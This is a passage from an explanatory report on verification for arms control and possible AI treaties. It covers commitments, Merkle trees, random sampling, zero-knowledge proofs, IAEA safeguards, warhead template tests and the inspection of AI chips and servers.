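If cheating would bring an operator $10 million and getting caught would cost him $50 million, the chance of detection has to exceed 20 per cent to deter him. If the inspector has only a 3 per cent chance of finding a breach, as with the single bad item among 10,000, getting caught has to cost more than 33 times the gain.

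This calculation assumes that the cheat keeps the gain even if the inspector catches him. If he would lose it, a slightly lower chance of detection is enough to deter him, about 17 per cent in the $10 million example. Aumann and Lindell's strictest definition requires that a cheat who is caught learns nothing, and they compare the weaker versions to letting a bank robber keep the money. A state that secretly trains an AI model may likewise keep the weights after an inspector discovers the training run. It may also expect a military advantage so large that no treaty penalty would outweigh it.

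False alarms make deterrence harder. *A system overview* points out that a mismatch in the records might come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Operators have less to fear if they can explain away every mismatch as a fault, but the agreement will soon collapse if the inspector treats every fault as a violation. If 1 per cent of honest items set off a false alarm, the sampling formula gives about a 95 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks on an entirely honest operator. The draft therefore recommends testing the system in advance to learn its typical faults, and agreeing on a procedure for investigating mismatches until both sides know the cause.

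The draft also notes that a state can practise its attacks in secret on a copy of the inspection system. It would then use only the attacks that worked reliably, so the inspector should not assume that every attempt carries the same risk as a first try.

### Commitments and guessable data

Sampling records is of little use if the operator can alter them after learning which ones the inspector will check. A commitment prevents this by fixing the records in advance without revealing them.

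The simplest way to commit to data is to publish its hash, but this can leak the data. Suppose an operator publishes the hash of the number of AI chips in a building. The inspector can't work backwards from the hash, but he can guess that the number is below a million. An ordinary laptop can hash every whole number up to a million in seconds, and the one whose hash matches is the number of chips. The same method works for a location on a list of known military bases, a date or a yes-or-no answer.

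The solution is to add a long random value before hashing. The operator picks a secret value r, joins it to the message m, and publishes

C = hash(r, m)

If r is 256 bits long, it has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many to try, so an inspector who guesses m correctly cannot confirm the guess. To open the commitment later, the operator reveals r and m, and the inspector hashes them and compares the result with C.

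A good commitment is hiding, meaning C doesn't reveal the message m, and binding, meaning the operator can't later open C to a different message. Binding depends on the operator being unable to find two inputs with the same hash. This dependence matters when the two sides distrust each other's technology. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a system for the United States and Russia that places an American hash and a Russian hash side by side. To change a committed record unnoticed, a cheater would need a new record that matched both hashes.

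In Perry's system, each event in a warhead's life, such as a repair or a journey, creates a record with fields such as the time, place and type of work. The owner hides each field with a different random value, so the other country can later ask to see the place, for example, without learning the names of the staff.

Commitments can also protect the random choice from an inspector who might secretly favour records he wants to spy on, and from an operator who might try to predict the choice. *Accountable Algorithms* (2012), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives a solution for airport searches. In the morning, the US Transportation Security Administration picks a secret number R and publishes a commitment to it. Officials then roll dice in public to get a number Q. The sum of R and Q is the day's key, and a published formula combines the key with each passenger's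 name to decide whether to search that person.

Passengers can't predict the decision because they don't know R, and the TSA can't steer it towards particular people because it fixed R before anyone rolled the dice. The TSA opens the commitment at the end of the day, so passengers can then repeat the calculation themselves. An inspector and an operator could pick records from a data centre in the same way.

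### A Merkle tree worked by hand

An operator with millions of records can commit to them all by publishing a single short code, which is more convenient than publishing a commitment to each. A Merkle tree produces this code by hashing each record, then hashing the hashes in pairs until only one is left, called the root.

Consider a tree whose four entries have hashes of 12, 47, 85 and 31. Real hashes are far too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses two-digit numbers. The combined hash of a pair is the last two digits of 7 times the left number plus 3 times the right number.

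| Part of the tree | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 1 and 2 | 7 × 12 + 3 × 47 = 225 | 25 |
| Entries 3 and 4 | 7 × 85 + 3 × 31 = 688 | 88 |
| Root | 7 × 25 + 3 × 88 = 439 | 39 |

The operator publishes the root, 39. Later, the inspector asks for entry 2. The operator shows him the entry and the numbers 12 and 88. The inspector hashes the entry to get 47, combines 12 with 47 to get 25, and combines 25 with 88 to get 39. This matches the published root, so entry 2 was in the tree when the operator published the root. The inspector has not seen the other three entries.

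If the operator had altered entry 2 so that its hash became 48, the inspector would have got 28 and then 60, which doesn't match 39. A cheat could easily find other values that lead to 39 with these toy numbers, but nobody knows a feasible way to do so with a real hash. Since 12 is a hash of entry 1, the operator should add a random value to that entry before hashing if it is guessable.

Such a proof stays short even for a large tree, because doubling the number of entries adds only one more hash. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a prototype tested on a log of 80 million events. The prototype needed only about 3 kilobytes to prove that any chosen event was in the log. An older method, in which each hash covers only the latest event and the hash before it, might have needed 800 megabytes.

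### Proving that nobody has rewritten a log

A data centre constantly produces new records, so its root keeps changing. The inspector then has to check that the log is append-only, meaning that the operator has only added entries and has not altered or removed old ones.

Suppose the inspector visited when the example tree had only three entries. The root then combined 25, for entries 1 and 2, with 85, for entry 3. That gives 7 × 25 + 3 × 85 = 430, so he wrote down 30. After the operator adds entry 4 and publishes the new root, 39, he gives the inspector three numbers: 25, 85 and 31.

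The inspector first combines 25 with 85 and gets his old root, 30. He then combines 85 with 31 to get 88, and 25 with 88 to get the new root, 39. Both roots come from the same values for the first three entries, so the operator has not changed them. This is called a consistency proof. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, is a technical specification for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. It shows that these proofs also grow very slowly. For a log of 10 million entries, the inspector would need at most 25 hashes.

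The check works only if the inspector has kept the old root. The Certificate Transparency guide *Verifiable data structures* warns that if no record of past roots is kept, a dishonest operator could alter an entry and recalculate the whole tree without detection.

An operator might also keep two versions of the log and show a different one to each inspector. Each version would pass every test on its own. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their specification doesn't solve this problem and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. Inspectors can detect this by comparing the roots they received, or the operator can publish each root where everyone can see it.

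A tamper-evident log also needs someone to examine it. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will check a particular root can tamper with the entries it covers. But inspectors don't have to check every root, because if each one has some chance of being checked, an operator who tampers regularly will almost certainly get caught.

### Sampling from a committed record

Commitments and random sampling work best together. The design in *A system overview* relies on network monitors that, like the device Cankaya and colleagues describe, send the inspector only hashes of a data centre's traffic. The operator stores the traffic. The inspector later picks hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching traffic to a secure facility, which analyses it and reports only what the two sides have agreed to disclose.

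The operator must commit to his records before he learns which ones will be sampled. Otherwise, he could make those records honest and falsify the rest. Once he has committed, he can only produce the original of a sampled record or refuse, so the two sides should agree in advance to treat an unexplained refusal as a failed check.

Suppose an operator hides a forbidden training run that spans 10 million committed segments, and the inspector checks one segment in every million at random. The run escapes only if he misses all 10 million of them. The probability of this is

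(1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻¹⁰

or about 1 in 22,000. The inspector has looked at about ten segments of the run, and the operator has kept the other 9,999,990 secret.

Smaller runs are much harder to catch. A run of a million segments escapes detection about 37 per cent of the time, and a run of 100,000 escapes about 90 per cent. The inspector therefore has to decide what size of run would matter and set the sampling rate to match. The calculation also assumes that a single segment is enough to reveal the breach. If each segment of a forbidden run looks like ordinary work, the inspector may check ten of them without noticing anything wrong.

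### Zero-knowledge proofs

Opening a sample still reveals some of the operator's data, even if only to a secure facility. A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator show that a statement about the data is true without revealing anything else.

*ZKPs* (Kassaras and Maglaras, 2020) gives an example with two balls, one red and one green but otherwise identical. The inspector is colour-blind and suspects that they are the same. The operator wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is red. The inspector hides both balls behind his back and shows one. He puts it back, tosses a coin to decide whether to switch, and shows a ball again. The operator says whether it is the same ball. They repeat this many times.

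The game has the properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

- **Completeness.** If the balls really differ, an honest operator gets every answer right, and the inspector accepts the claim.
- **Soundness.** If the balls are the same, the operator can only guess. He has a 1 in 2 chance of being right once, but a chance of less than 1 in a million of being right 20 times in a row.
- **Zero knowledge.** The inspector learns only that the balls differ. He already knew each time whether he had switched, so he could have written out the correct answers himself.

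A recording of the game would not convince anyone else, because the inspector could have written out the answers. A sceptic might suspect that he and the operator had agreed on the switches beforehand. This would be awkward for a treaty with many members, since each would have to play the game itself.

Kassaras and Maglaras describe Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir's method, in which the operator derives the random choices from a hash instead of waiting for the inspector to make them. The proof becomes a single message that anyone can check. But the operator could then make many attempts to cheat in private, so a 1 in a million chance of success per attempt would be far too high. Practical systems make that chance so small that no realistic amount of computing would make cheating feasible.

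Perry's warhead system requires such a proof each time a country records an event, to show that the hidden record follows the treaty's rules. For example, a journey must take a permitted length of time, and dismantlement must happen at an approved site. In tests of a prototype with invented data, creating a proof took about 37 minutes, including preparation, but checking it took less than 25 milliseconds. If a blizzard delays a train for longer than the rules allow, the country can't produce the normal proof, so it has to declare an exception and explain it. The other side can accept the explanation or ask for a joint investigation.

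Researchers have built similar systems for AI models, whose calculations are vastly larger than a check on one warhead record.

The guarantees also depend on correct design and setup. Many compact proof systems, including the one Perry uses, need someone to generate shared starting values. Anyone who kept the secrets used to generate them could forge proofs that look valid. Kassaras and Maglaras describe newer systems that avoid this step. They also mention that a mathematical mistake in a research paper on the proofs behind the cryptocurrency Zcash could have let someone create unlimited counterfeit coins. Experts can take years to notice such mistakes.

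### False records and missing records

A commitment fixes data but does not make it true. An operator who records that a warhead is in Texas when it is in Germany can still commit to the false record, place it in an append-only log and prove that it obeys every rule. The inspector can be sure only that the operator has not changed the record since committing to it. Crosby and Wallach likewise note that a malicious user can insert garbage into a log, which will preserve it perfectly.

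Perry accepts that any such system relies on accurate data. He argues that the United States and Russia have good reasons to keep their warhead databases accurate, because errors could lead to lost or stolen weapons and foreign satellites might expose a fake database. These are sensible reasons to expect honest records of most warheads, but they are weaker for a small secret stockpile, since a country could keep accurate records of it on a separate list.

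The proofs also wouldn't reveal that stockpile, because no proof about committed data can show that the operator committed all his data. Random sampling can't find missing items either, because the inspector picks only from the declared list. To find them, the inspector needs evidence from outside the declaration, such as satellite images, physical inspections or records of chip sales.

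## Nuclear inspections and experiments that hide the measurement

Operators of civilian nuclear plants let inspectors measure most of what they hold, and the inspectors collect other evidence to check that the plants have declared everything. A state with nuclear weapons will not allow the same access to a warhead, because a detailed measurement would reveal its design. Treaties between nuclear powers have therefore mostly counted missiles, and physicists have looked for ways to test a warhead without anyone learning what the test measured.

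### How the IAEA keeps track of nuclear material

The IAEA starts with bookkeeping. A plant's operator records how much uranium and plutonium the plant has at the start of a period, how much arrives and how much leaves. Inspectors then compare the amount that should remain with the amount they find:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts with 500 kilograms, receives 200 and ships 180 should have 520 left. If the inspectors find 515, five kilograms are unaccounted for. Someone may have taken them, but material also sticks to pipes, and every measurement has some error.

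The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. In 2022 the agency had 230,754 significant quantities under its supervision. Ordinary measurement errors at a large plant can hide several significant quantities. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

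Inspectors can't measure every container, so they pick some at random. Suppose a store has 500 containers, each declared to hold 1 kilogram of uranium-235. A cheat who wants 25 kilograms could empty 25 of them. An inspector who checks 57 containers has about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one empty one. The cheat could instead take 100 grams from each of 250 containers. Five random checks would very probably include at least one of these, but the inspector would need an instrument accurate enough to detect that a tenth of the material was missing.

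Inspectors make quick checks on many items and exact ones on a few. According to the IAEA, they identify material on the spot with handheld gamma-ray monitors and send samples in vials to the agency's laboratories. They also collect tiny particles that can reveal undeclared nuclear work. A tutorial from NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, adds that inspectors compare each plant with the design the state has submitted, to confirm that nobody has misused the plant.

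Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. For more than thirty years, inspectors used a metal cap seal with unique markings on its inner surfaces. The agency recorded the markings before issuing each seal, and inspectors later returned it to headquarters for comparison. This made it harder to substitute a counterfeit, one of the attacks in the Los Alamos tests, but the agency learned of tampering only after the seal was returned. Inspectors can check the newer COBRA seal in place. The IAEA explains that closing the seal cuts random strands of a fibre-optic cable, creating a pattern of light that is recorded with a camera. Inspectors photograph the pattern again on the next visit and compare the two images.

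Cameras and radiation sensors record jobs that can take weeks, such as refuelling a reactor. They send encrypted data to the IAEA or store it for the next inspection. The agency calls the result "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where the nuclear material has been.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and other checks on site | 2,975 | 3,136 | nearly 3,000 |
| Seals installed or verified | 25,600 | 26,000 | more than 24,000 |
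| Cameras maintained | 1,414 | 1,376 | nearly 1,400 |
| Material and environmental samples | 1,120 | 1,165 | nearly 1,000 |

The IAEA's work on the ground hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, but it bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, up from 1,768 in 2023. The 2023 figures come from an IAEA summary, and the 2025 figures come from Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). These figures measure the agency's effort and can't show how much its inspectors missed.

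The agency's conclusions have barely changed either. El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the results for 2025, says 138 states had both a full inspection agreement and the additional protocol. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, the same number as the year before. For the other 63, it could conclude only that declared material was in peaceful use.

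Iran shows how much the inspection system depends on access. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, as it reminded Iran in a letter (IAEA, 2025). After military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could not reach the affected facilities. The agency warned Iran that it could not rule out diversion without new declarations and access to check them (IAEA, 2026). Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable. By June 2026, according to Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?*, inspectors had gone nearly a year without verifying the uranium, and the agency reported a loss of continuity of knowledge. This does not prove that Iran diverted anything, but the old seals and recordings cannot show what happened to the uranium during that time,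 so inspectors would have to find it and measure it again.

### The factory gate at Votkinsk

Inspectors had much less freedom under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The first stage of the SS-20, a banned Soviet missile, looked very similar to that of the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The Soviet Union assembled the SS-25 at Votkinsk and shipped it in closed canisters. American inspectors needed to know that no canister held an SS-20, but Soviet officials didn't want them to study the SS-25.

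The treaty let up to thirty Americans live beside the plant and watch its gate around the clock. Soviet inspectors had the same right at a rocket-motor plant in Utah. The Americans could ignore any vehicle too small or too light to carry the banned missile or its longest stage. They could X-ray canisters with a machine called CargoScan, which imaged an agreed part of the missile so they could compare its dimensions with those of an SS-20. Up to eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and look inside.

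The Americans and Soviets had agreed in principle on the CargoScan machine, but they still disagreed about operating procedures. Because of this dispute, Soviet officials sent several missiles out of the gate unscanned in March 1990, soon after the Americans declared CargoScan ready. The governments resolved the dispute, and the monitoring continued until 2001.

Inspectors measured neutrons at former SS-20 bases where the Soviet Union had stationed SS-25s. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one. Plutonium gives off neutrons that pass through the wall of a canister, so three warheads produce a different pattern of readings from one. The two countries measured both types of missile in 1989 to establish these patterns, and inspectors could then compare a canister's neutron counts against them. The counts revealed little about a warhead's design, partly because the detector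 did not record the neutrons' energies.

Both methods worked well because they only had to answer a narrow question about two known missiles. Neither could confirm that an object was a real warhead, and Perry notes that the treaty did not provide for this. Later treaties on long-range weapons also counted warheads mainly through the missiles and bombers that carried them.

### Three inspections or seven

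Limits on inspectors leave some uncertainty, and governments have to decide how much to accept. In early 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but couldn't always distinguish a small one from an earthquake, so the Western countries wanted to send inspectors to some of the suspicious sites. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, while the United States, which had earlier demanded many more, asked for seven.

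Suppose that seismometers recorded 50 unexplained events a year and that inspectors chose among them at random.

| Secret tests among the 50 events | Chance that 3 inspections find one | Chance that 7 inspections find one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 10 | 50% | 81% |

Real inspectors would have done better than this by picking the most suspicious events, but seven inspections would probably still have missed a single test. Three inspections would have posed a real risk of detection to a country planning a series of tests. The difference matters only if a few undetected tests would have brought a large military advantage. Statistics can't determine whether they would have, or how much spying a government should tolerate in return for more inspections.

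The two sides did not agree on the number of inspections or on how they would work. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal, and the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out hundreds more of those. Americans who rejected three inspections as too few avoided the risk that the Soviet Union would secretly break a full ban, but the treaty they got allowed it to keep testing underground.

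### Attributes, templates and information barriers

A treaty that limited warheads directly would require inspectors to tell real ones from fakes. Otherwise, a state could dismantle fakes in front of the inspectors and keep its weapons.

An attribute test checks for properties that any warhead of a certain kind should have. In the late 1990s, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a test to confirm that a container held plutonium, that the plutonium was weapons-grade, and that its mass was above an agreed minimum. The test would detect a steel dummy, but a state could pass it with a large enough lump of weapons-grade plutonium instead of a warhead.

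A template test takes detailed radiation measurements of the object and of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, then checks whether the two match. The test is much harder to fool, because a fake has to resemble the whole warhead. But the stored measurement, or template, may contain design secrets.

Either test can use an information barrier, a device that takes the secret measurement, analyses it and shows the inspector only an agreed answer, such as a green light for "pass" or a red one for "fail". It is difficult to decide who should build the device, because the inspector may fear that the operator would hide a switch in it that always turns the light green, while the operator may fear that the inspector would hide a memory in it that keeps the measurement. Both can examine the device beforehand, but modern electronics have many places to hide such parts. Philippe, Goldston and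 colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, report that a trusted version has so far proved difficult to build.

### A secret count that adds up to a known number

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a template test in which nobody measures the secret during the inspection. It is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof. The test shines neutrons through a warhead onto a group of detectors, as a customs scanner shines X-rays through a container. The number of neutrons reaching each detector depends on the material in their path, so the counts form a picture of the design.

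To hide the picture, the operator gives each detector a secret starting count, called a preload. He chooses each preload so that adding the neutrons that pass through a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total. The table shows this for three detectors and a total of 1,000.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preload (secret) | 400 | 700 | 450 |
| Neutrons through a genuine warhead (secret) | 600 | 300 | 550 |
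| **Total the inspector sees** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Neutrons through a fake (secret) | 600 | 550 | 550 |
| **Total the inspector sees** | **1,000** | **1,250** | **1,000** |

A genuine warhead produces the same total at every detector, which the inspector could have predicted before the test. The fake has too little material in front of the second detector, so that detector's total differs from the others.

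Philippe and colleagues describe how an inspection would proceed:

1. The two sides agree on the total and on how much the counts may vary. The operator supplies the detectors, and the inspector takes some home to check that they work as claimed.
2. The operator privately measures his warheads from many directions and at several neutron energies, then prepares preloads for each combination.
3. The inspector names a direction and an energy.
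4. The operator brings out one set of preloaded detectors for each object, including the reference warhead. The inspector decides at random which set goes with which object.
5. They expose the objects to the neutrons, each side monitoring the strength of the beam with its own equipment.
6. They count the result together. The inspector can also have some detectors reset and exposed again, to make sure they were working.

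Neutrons arrive at random, so real totals would vary around 1,000, typically by about 32 (the square root of 1,000). This variation must not reveal anything either. If the operator could load exactly 400 counts into the first detector every time, the only variation would come from the 600 neutrons that passed through the warhead. It would typically be about 24, and an inspector who saw many results could work back to 600. The operator prevents this by loading the detectors with a neutron beam too, so the preload varies in the same way. The total then varies as much as any neutron count of about 1,000 would, regardless of how much of it came from the preload.

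### Why the inspector chooses at random

The operator could try to cheat by making a preload that matches a fake, but the inspector's random choice in step 4 makes this risky.

Suppose an inspector is comparing a genuine reference warhead with a fake. If the operator prepares both sets of detectors for the genuine warhead, the fake produces an uneven result and fails. The operator has a better chance of passing off the fake if he prepares one set for each object. But the inspector can't tell the sets apart and has a 1 in 2 chance of swapping them, which would make both results wrong.

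The operator therefore survives one round with probability 1/2. If he prepares new detectors for each round and the inspector makes a new random choice, he survives k rounds with probability

1/2 × 1/2 × … × 1/2 = 1/2ᵏ

This is about 3 per cent after five rounds and 0.1 per cent after ten.

A single round is more effective with more objects. With ten objects, one genuine and nine fake, the operator escapes detection only if the inspector gives the one genuine set of detectors to the reference, a 1 in 10 chance. Mixing five fakes with five genuine warheads would be worse for him, because there are 252 ways to divide ten sets of detectors into two groups of five and only one would hide the fakes.

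Real measurements can also miss a mismatch. If this happens with probability β, Philippe and colleagues calculate that a cheat with n objects survives a round with a probability of at most

1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

If the test has a 10 per cent chance of missing a mismatch, a cheater has a 19 per cent chance of passing one round with ten objects and a 55 per cent chance with two. With two objects, the chance of passing ten rounds is about 0.25 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent if the test never missed a mismatch.

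The formula holds only if the inspector tests in a direction and at an energy that would expose the fake. The two sides can be sure that a revealing combination exists only if their physics is right, and the inspector may not know which one it is. Suppose a fake looks genuine from 19 of 20 directions. An inspector who chooses a direction at random each round has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the revealing one, and then a 1 in 2 chance of swapping the detectors, so the cheat goes undetected through ten rounds about 78 per cent of the time. More rounds would help, but working out in advance which directions and energies best expose likely fakes would help more.

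Repetition also increases the risk of a false alarm. If a genuine warhead has a 1 per cent chance of failing each round, it has about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least once in ten rounds. The sides would have to agree on retests before testing began.

The operator has another reason to be honest, because a mismatch between the preload and the object leaves a partial picture in the result that may reveal design secrets. An operator who loads the wrong detectors by mistake runs the same risk, which may make states more reluctant to use the method.

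### The 2016 experiment

Philippe and colleagues tested the measurement at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They used two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of warhead parts, and covered them with an aluminium hood to imitate a closed container. A generator sent a beam of fast neutrons through the cubes to a row of seven detectors just over a metre away.

The detectors were glass tubes of gel containing drops of liquid about a tenth of a millimetre wide. When a neutron with enough energy interacts with a drop, the drop turns into a bubble about six times as wide. The bubbles remain, so the operator can preload a tube with some before the inspection adds more. Ten minutes under high pressure turns them back into drops. The tubes have no electronics in which either side could hide a switch or a memory.

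The researchers photographed the tubes and counted the bubbles. Bubbles hid one another in the photographs, so the researchers kept each exposure to about 120 bubbles per detector and added up ten exposures, for an expected total of 1,191. They then compared five arrangements of cubes with the flat result expected from a genuine object.

| Arrangement behind the hood | Chance that a genuine object would deviate as much |
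|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | less than 1 in a quadrillion |
| One steel cube added | less than 1 in a quadrillion |
| One steel cube removed | less than 1 in a quadrillion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The matching object gave a flat result with about the expected scatter, and the three larger changes were unmistakable. The fake in the last row would have passed if the two sides had agreed to reject genuine objects no more than once in 100 inspections. The researchers suggest stricter criteria or repeated tests for such cases. Collecting more bubbles would also help, since four times as many would double the difference relative to the random scatter.

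How well the method hides the design also depends on how carefully the operator prepares the preloads. A simplified calculation made them wrong by up to 2 per cent. For a preload of 600 bubbles, that is an error of up to 12, too small to detect within the scatter of a single inspection. Averaging over 100 identical warheads would reduce the scatter to about 3.5 bubbles, and the inspector could begin to detect the error. The size of the error depends on the preload, so it would reveal something about the design. The operator can prevent this by measuring more precisely beforehand.

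The experiment used one neutron energy and measured from only one direction, so a cheat could rearrange cubes one behind another without changing their combined shadow much. It involved no uranium or plutonium, which can produce extra neutrons when the beam hits them. The researchers also loaded the detectors to match the reference every time, which tested whether the equipment could recognise a fake but left out the guessing game against a determined cheat. The experiment is good evidence that secret counts can add up to a flat result in practice, but much weaker evidence about real warheads.

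### Later experiments

Other physicists have tried to make the comparison more sensitive to materials. Two metals can look similar when imaged with fast neutrons, and isotopes of the same metal can be even harder to tell apart. A warhead needs particular isotopes, so an obvious way to cheat is to make a fake with cheaper uranium.

In 2016, R. Scott Kemp and colleagues at MIT proposed comparing warheads with a reference using a beam of high-energy photons, which particular isotopes absorb and re-emit at characteristic energies. The beam passes through the warhead and then hits a foil whose composition only the operator knows. The inspector measures radiation from the foil, which depends on both the foil and the warhead, so he can't work out the composition of either. He can still check that the reference and the inspected object give the same reading with the same foil.

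Ezra Engel and Areg Danagoulian, also at MIT, demonstrated a related method in 2019, with other metals in place of weapons material. It uses slower neutrons, which particular isotopes absorb at sharply defined energies, and could expose substitutions that a test with fast neutrons might miss.

Perry lists these among several methods for testing physical systems and objects, and notes that such methods often rely on specialised hardware and limited, one-time measurements. A successful test shows that an object matched the reference on the day of the test, but not where the object was a year earlier or how many others exist.

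### Encrypted declarations

States could answer some of those questions by exchanging lists of their warheads, but a list of locations would be valuable to an enemy. The physicist Richard Garwin suggested in 1990 that NATO and the Soviet Union could exchange commitments to lists of their conventional forces' positions. Each side could later ask to see part of the other's list and confirm that nobody had changed it. A 2005 report from the US National Academies applied the same idea to nuclear stockpiles and called such sealed lists "escrows".

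Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten developed the escrow idea in 2019, with North Korea as their example. A state would commit to a full list of its nuclear sites at the start of negotiations and reveal the entries in stages, as talks progressed and inspectors visited each site. If satellite images later showed an unexplained building, inspectors could ask the state to prove that it was on the original list. If it wasn't, the state could not add it to match what inspectors already knew. Inspectors would still have to find such buildings by other means.

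A single list doesn't account for warheads being moved. Perry's 2025 system links the hidden records of each warhead into a chain called a "passport". Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so nobody can alter an old record without breaking the chain. Because the hash is also hidden, the other country receives a stream of commitments but can't tell which ones concern the same warhead, or even how many warheads there are.

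At agreed intervals, each country can challenge some of the other's entries. In Perry's example, Russia challenges one American entry and learns that a warhead underwent maintenance in Texas. It also sees the link to the previous entry. Since maintenance doesn't move a warhead, Russia can infer that the warhead was already in Texas when the United States made that earlier entry.

Such inferences make each challenge more useful, but an answer then reveals more than the fields the owner opens. Perry acknowledges that an observer could use satellite images to guess which records belong together. The timing of the messages might also reveal information, because owners have to send each record as soon as the event occurs. A sudden burst of messages could indicate that a country was moving its weapons. The two sides would need to work out what a series of answers reveals in total before deciding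 how many challenges to allow.

Perry's team consulted retired US officials who knew the American and Russian inventory systems, and a prototype was demonstrated to the US State Department in 2023. Storage would not be an obstacle, because the records the other side has to keep would take up about 22 gigabytes even with 10,000 updates a day for 30 years.

Perry expects the system to work alongside physical inspections. For example, inspectors could visit a storage site at short notice, count the warheads, and ask the owner to open a record for each one. A warhead without a record would show that the declaration was incomplete. The check would help only at sites the inspectors could visit.

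### Where the reference warhead comes from

Every template test depends on the reference being genuine. If an operator supplies a dummy as the reference and nine identical dummies for inspection, all ten will match. Repeating the test won't expose the dummies, because the operator is proving only that the objects are the same, which is true.

Philippe and colleagues suggest taking the reference warhead from a missile in active service, with the inspector choosing which one. A state relies on these missiles to deter attack, so it has good reason to put real warheads on them. If it has 400 missiles and puts dummies on 40, an inspector who picks one at random has a 10 per cent chance of getting a dummy. If the inspector picks three and compares them, the chance that all three are dummies is about 0.1 per cent. To be fairly sure of supplying a false reference, the state would have to disarm most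 of its missiles.

This argument is persuasive for warheads on long-range missiles, but it doesn't cover every weapon. States usually keep shorter-range warheads in storage, where a dummy would not reduce readiness. Each type of warhead also needs its own reference, and a retired type may no longer be on any missile. Even for deployed missiles, the inspector has to choose at short notice, before the operator can swap a warhead.

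Inspectors then have to make sure that nobody swaps the reference on its way to the test or in storage between tests. They would use seals, cameras and guards, so the comparison's mathematical guarantee would depend partly on the kind of seal that the Los Alamos team defeated in minutes. The operator can at least prepare the preloads from other warheads of the same type, which lets the inspector keep the reference under watch from the start.

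A warhead passport, which records a warhead's movements and replacement parts, would add some evidence about the reference's history. If the records went back years before the inspector chose the reference, an operator using a dummy would have had to invent entries long before knowing whether anyone would ask for them. But the inspector would still need a tag or serial number to tie the passport to the object being inspected.

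The inspector could also rule out the simplest dummies by running an attribute test on the reference alone, to confirm that it contains enough weapons-grade plutonium. But the test would require an information barrier that both sides trusted, and the bubble detectors were meant to avoid the need for one.

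## How compute and model weights differ from cargo

A shipping container is in one place at a time, and its contents stay the same until someone opens it. AI chips and servers are also physical goods, so inspectors can count and seal them. But model weights are files that people can copy without removing the original, and a workload may be over before an inspector arrives.

Customs services rely on seals, risk-based selection for inspection, images taken from outside, and records that are hard to falsify. All four are useful for tracking chips, but for weights and workloads, some stop working and others become much more powerful.

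### Counting and sealing servers

Inspectors could check AI chips much as nuclear inspectors check containers of uranium, by comparing a declared list with what they find. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that this is feasible. It roughly estimates that inspecting the data centres used for the largest AI projects would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear inspections, or less. The methods can be simple, since inspectors under the main US–Russian missile treaties mostly counted objects and measured their lengths.

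The number of chips is a bigger difficulty. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, note that millions of AI chips already exist and that checking all of them frequently would be infeasible. They suggest examining all the hardware in a data centre at the start, then returning for random checks and whenever the operator does maintenance. A few hundred random checks would probably reveal that 1 per cent of the chips on a list were missing.

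A cheat may put fakes in place of diverted hardware. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert billions of dollars' worth of AI servers to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). According to the indictment, as described in Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the defendants filled warehouses with non-working replicas so that the manufacturer's compliance staff would think the real servers were still in South-East Asia. Before a US government check in December 2025, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and labels and reattach them. According to prosecutors, surveillance cameras filmed the relabelling, and the dummies later fooled the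 government's auditors (Fortune, 2026).

The alleged trick resembles the cheap, low-tech attacks on seals at Los Alamos. But an inspector can make a server run a calculation, and he can't test a crate of furniture that way. The replicas didn't work, so switching on a few at random and giving them a calculation would have exposed them. A chip can also hold a secret key and use it to sign a number the inspector just made up, and moving a sticker to another machine would not move the key.

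Seals are less informative on servers than on containers, because a server has to keep working while sealed. Electricity and data still pass in and out of the cabinet. An intact seal is evidence that nobody has swapped the chips, but the chips could have run anything while the seal was in place.

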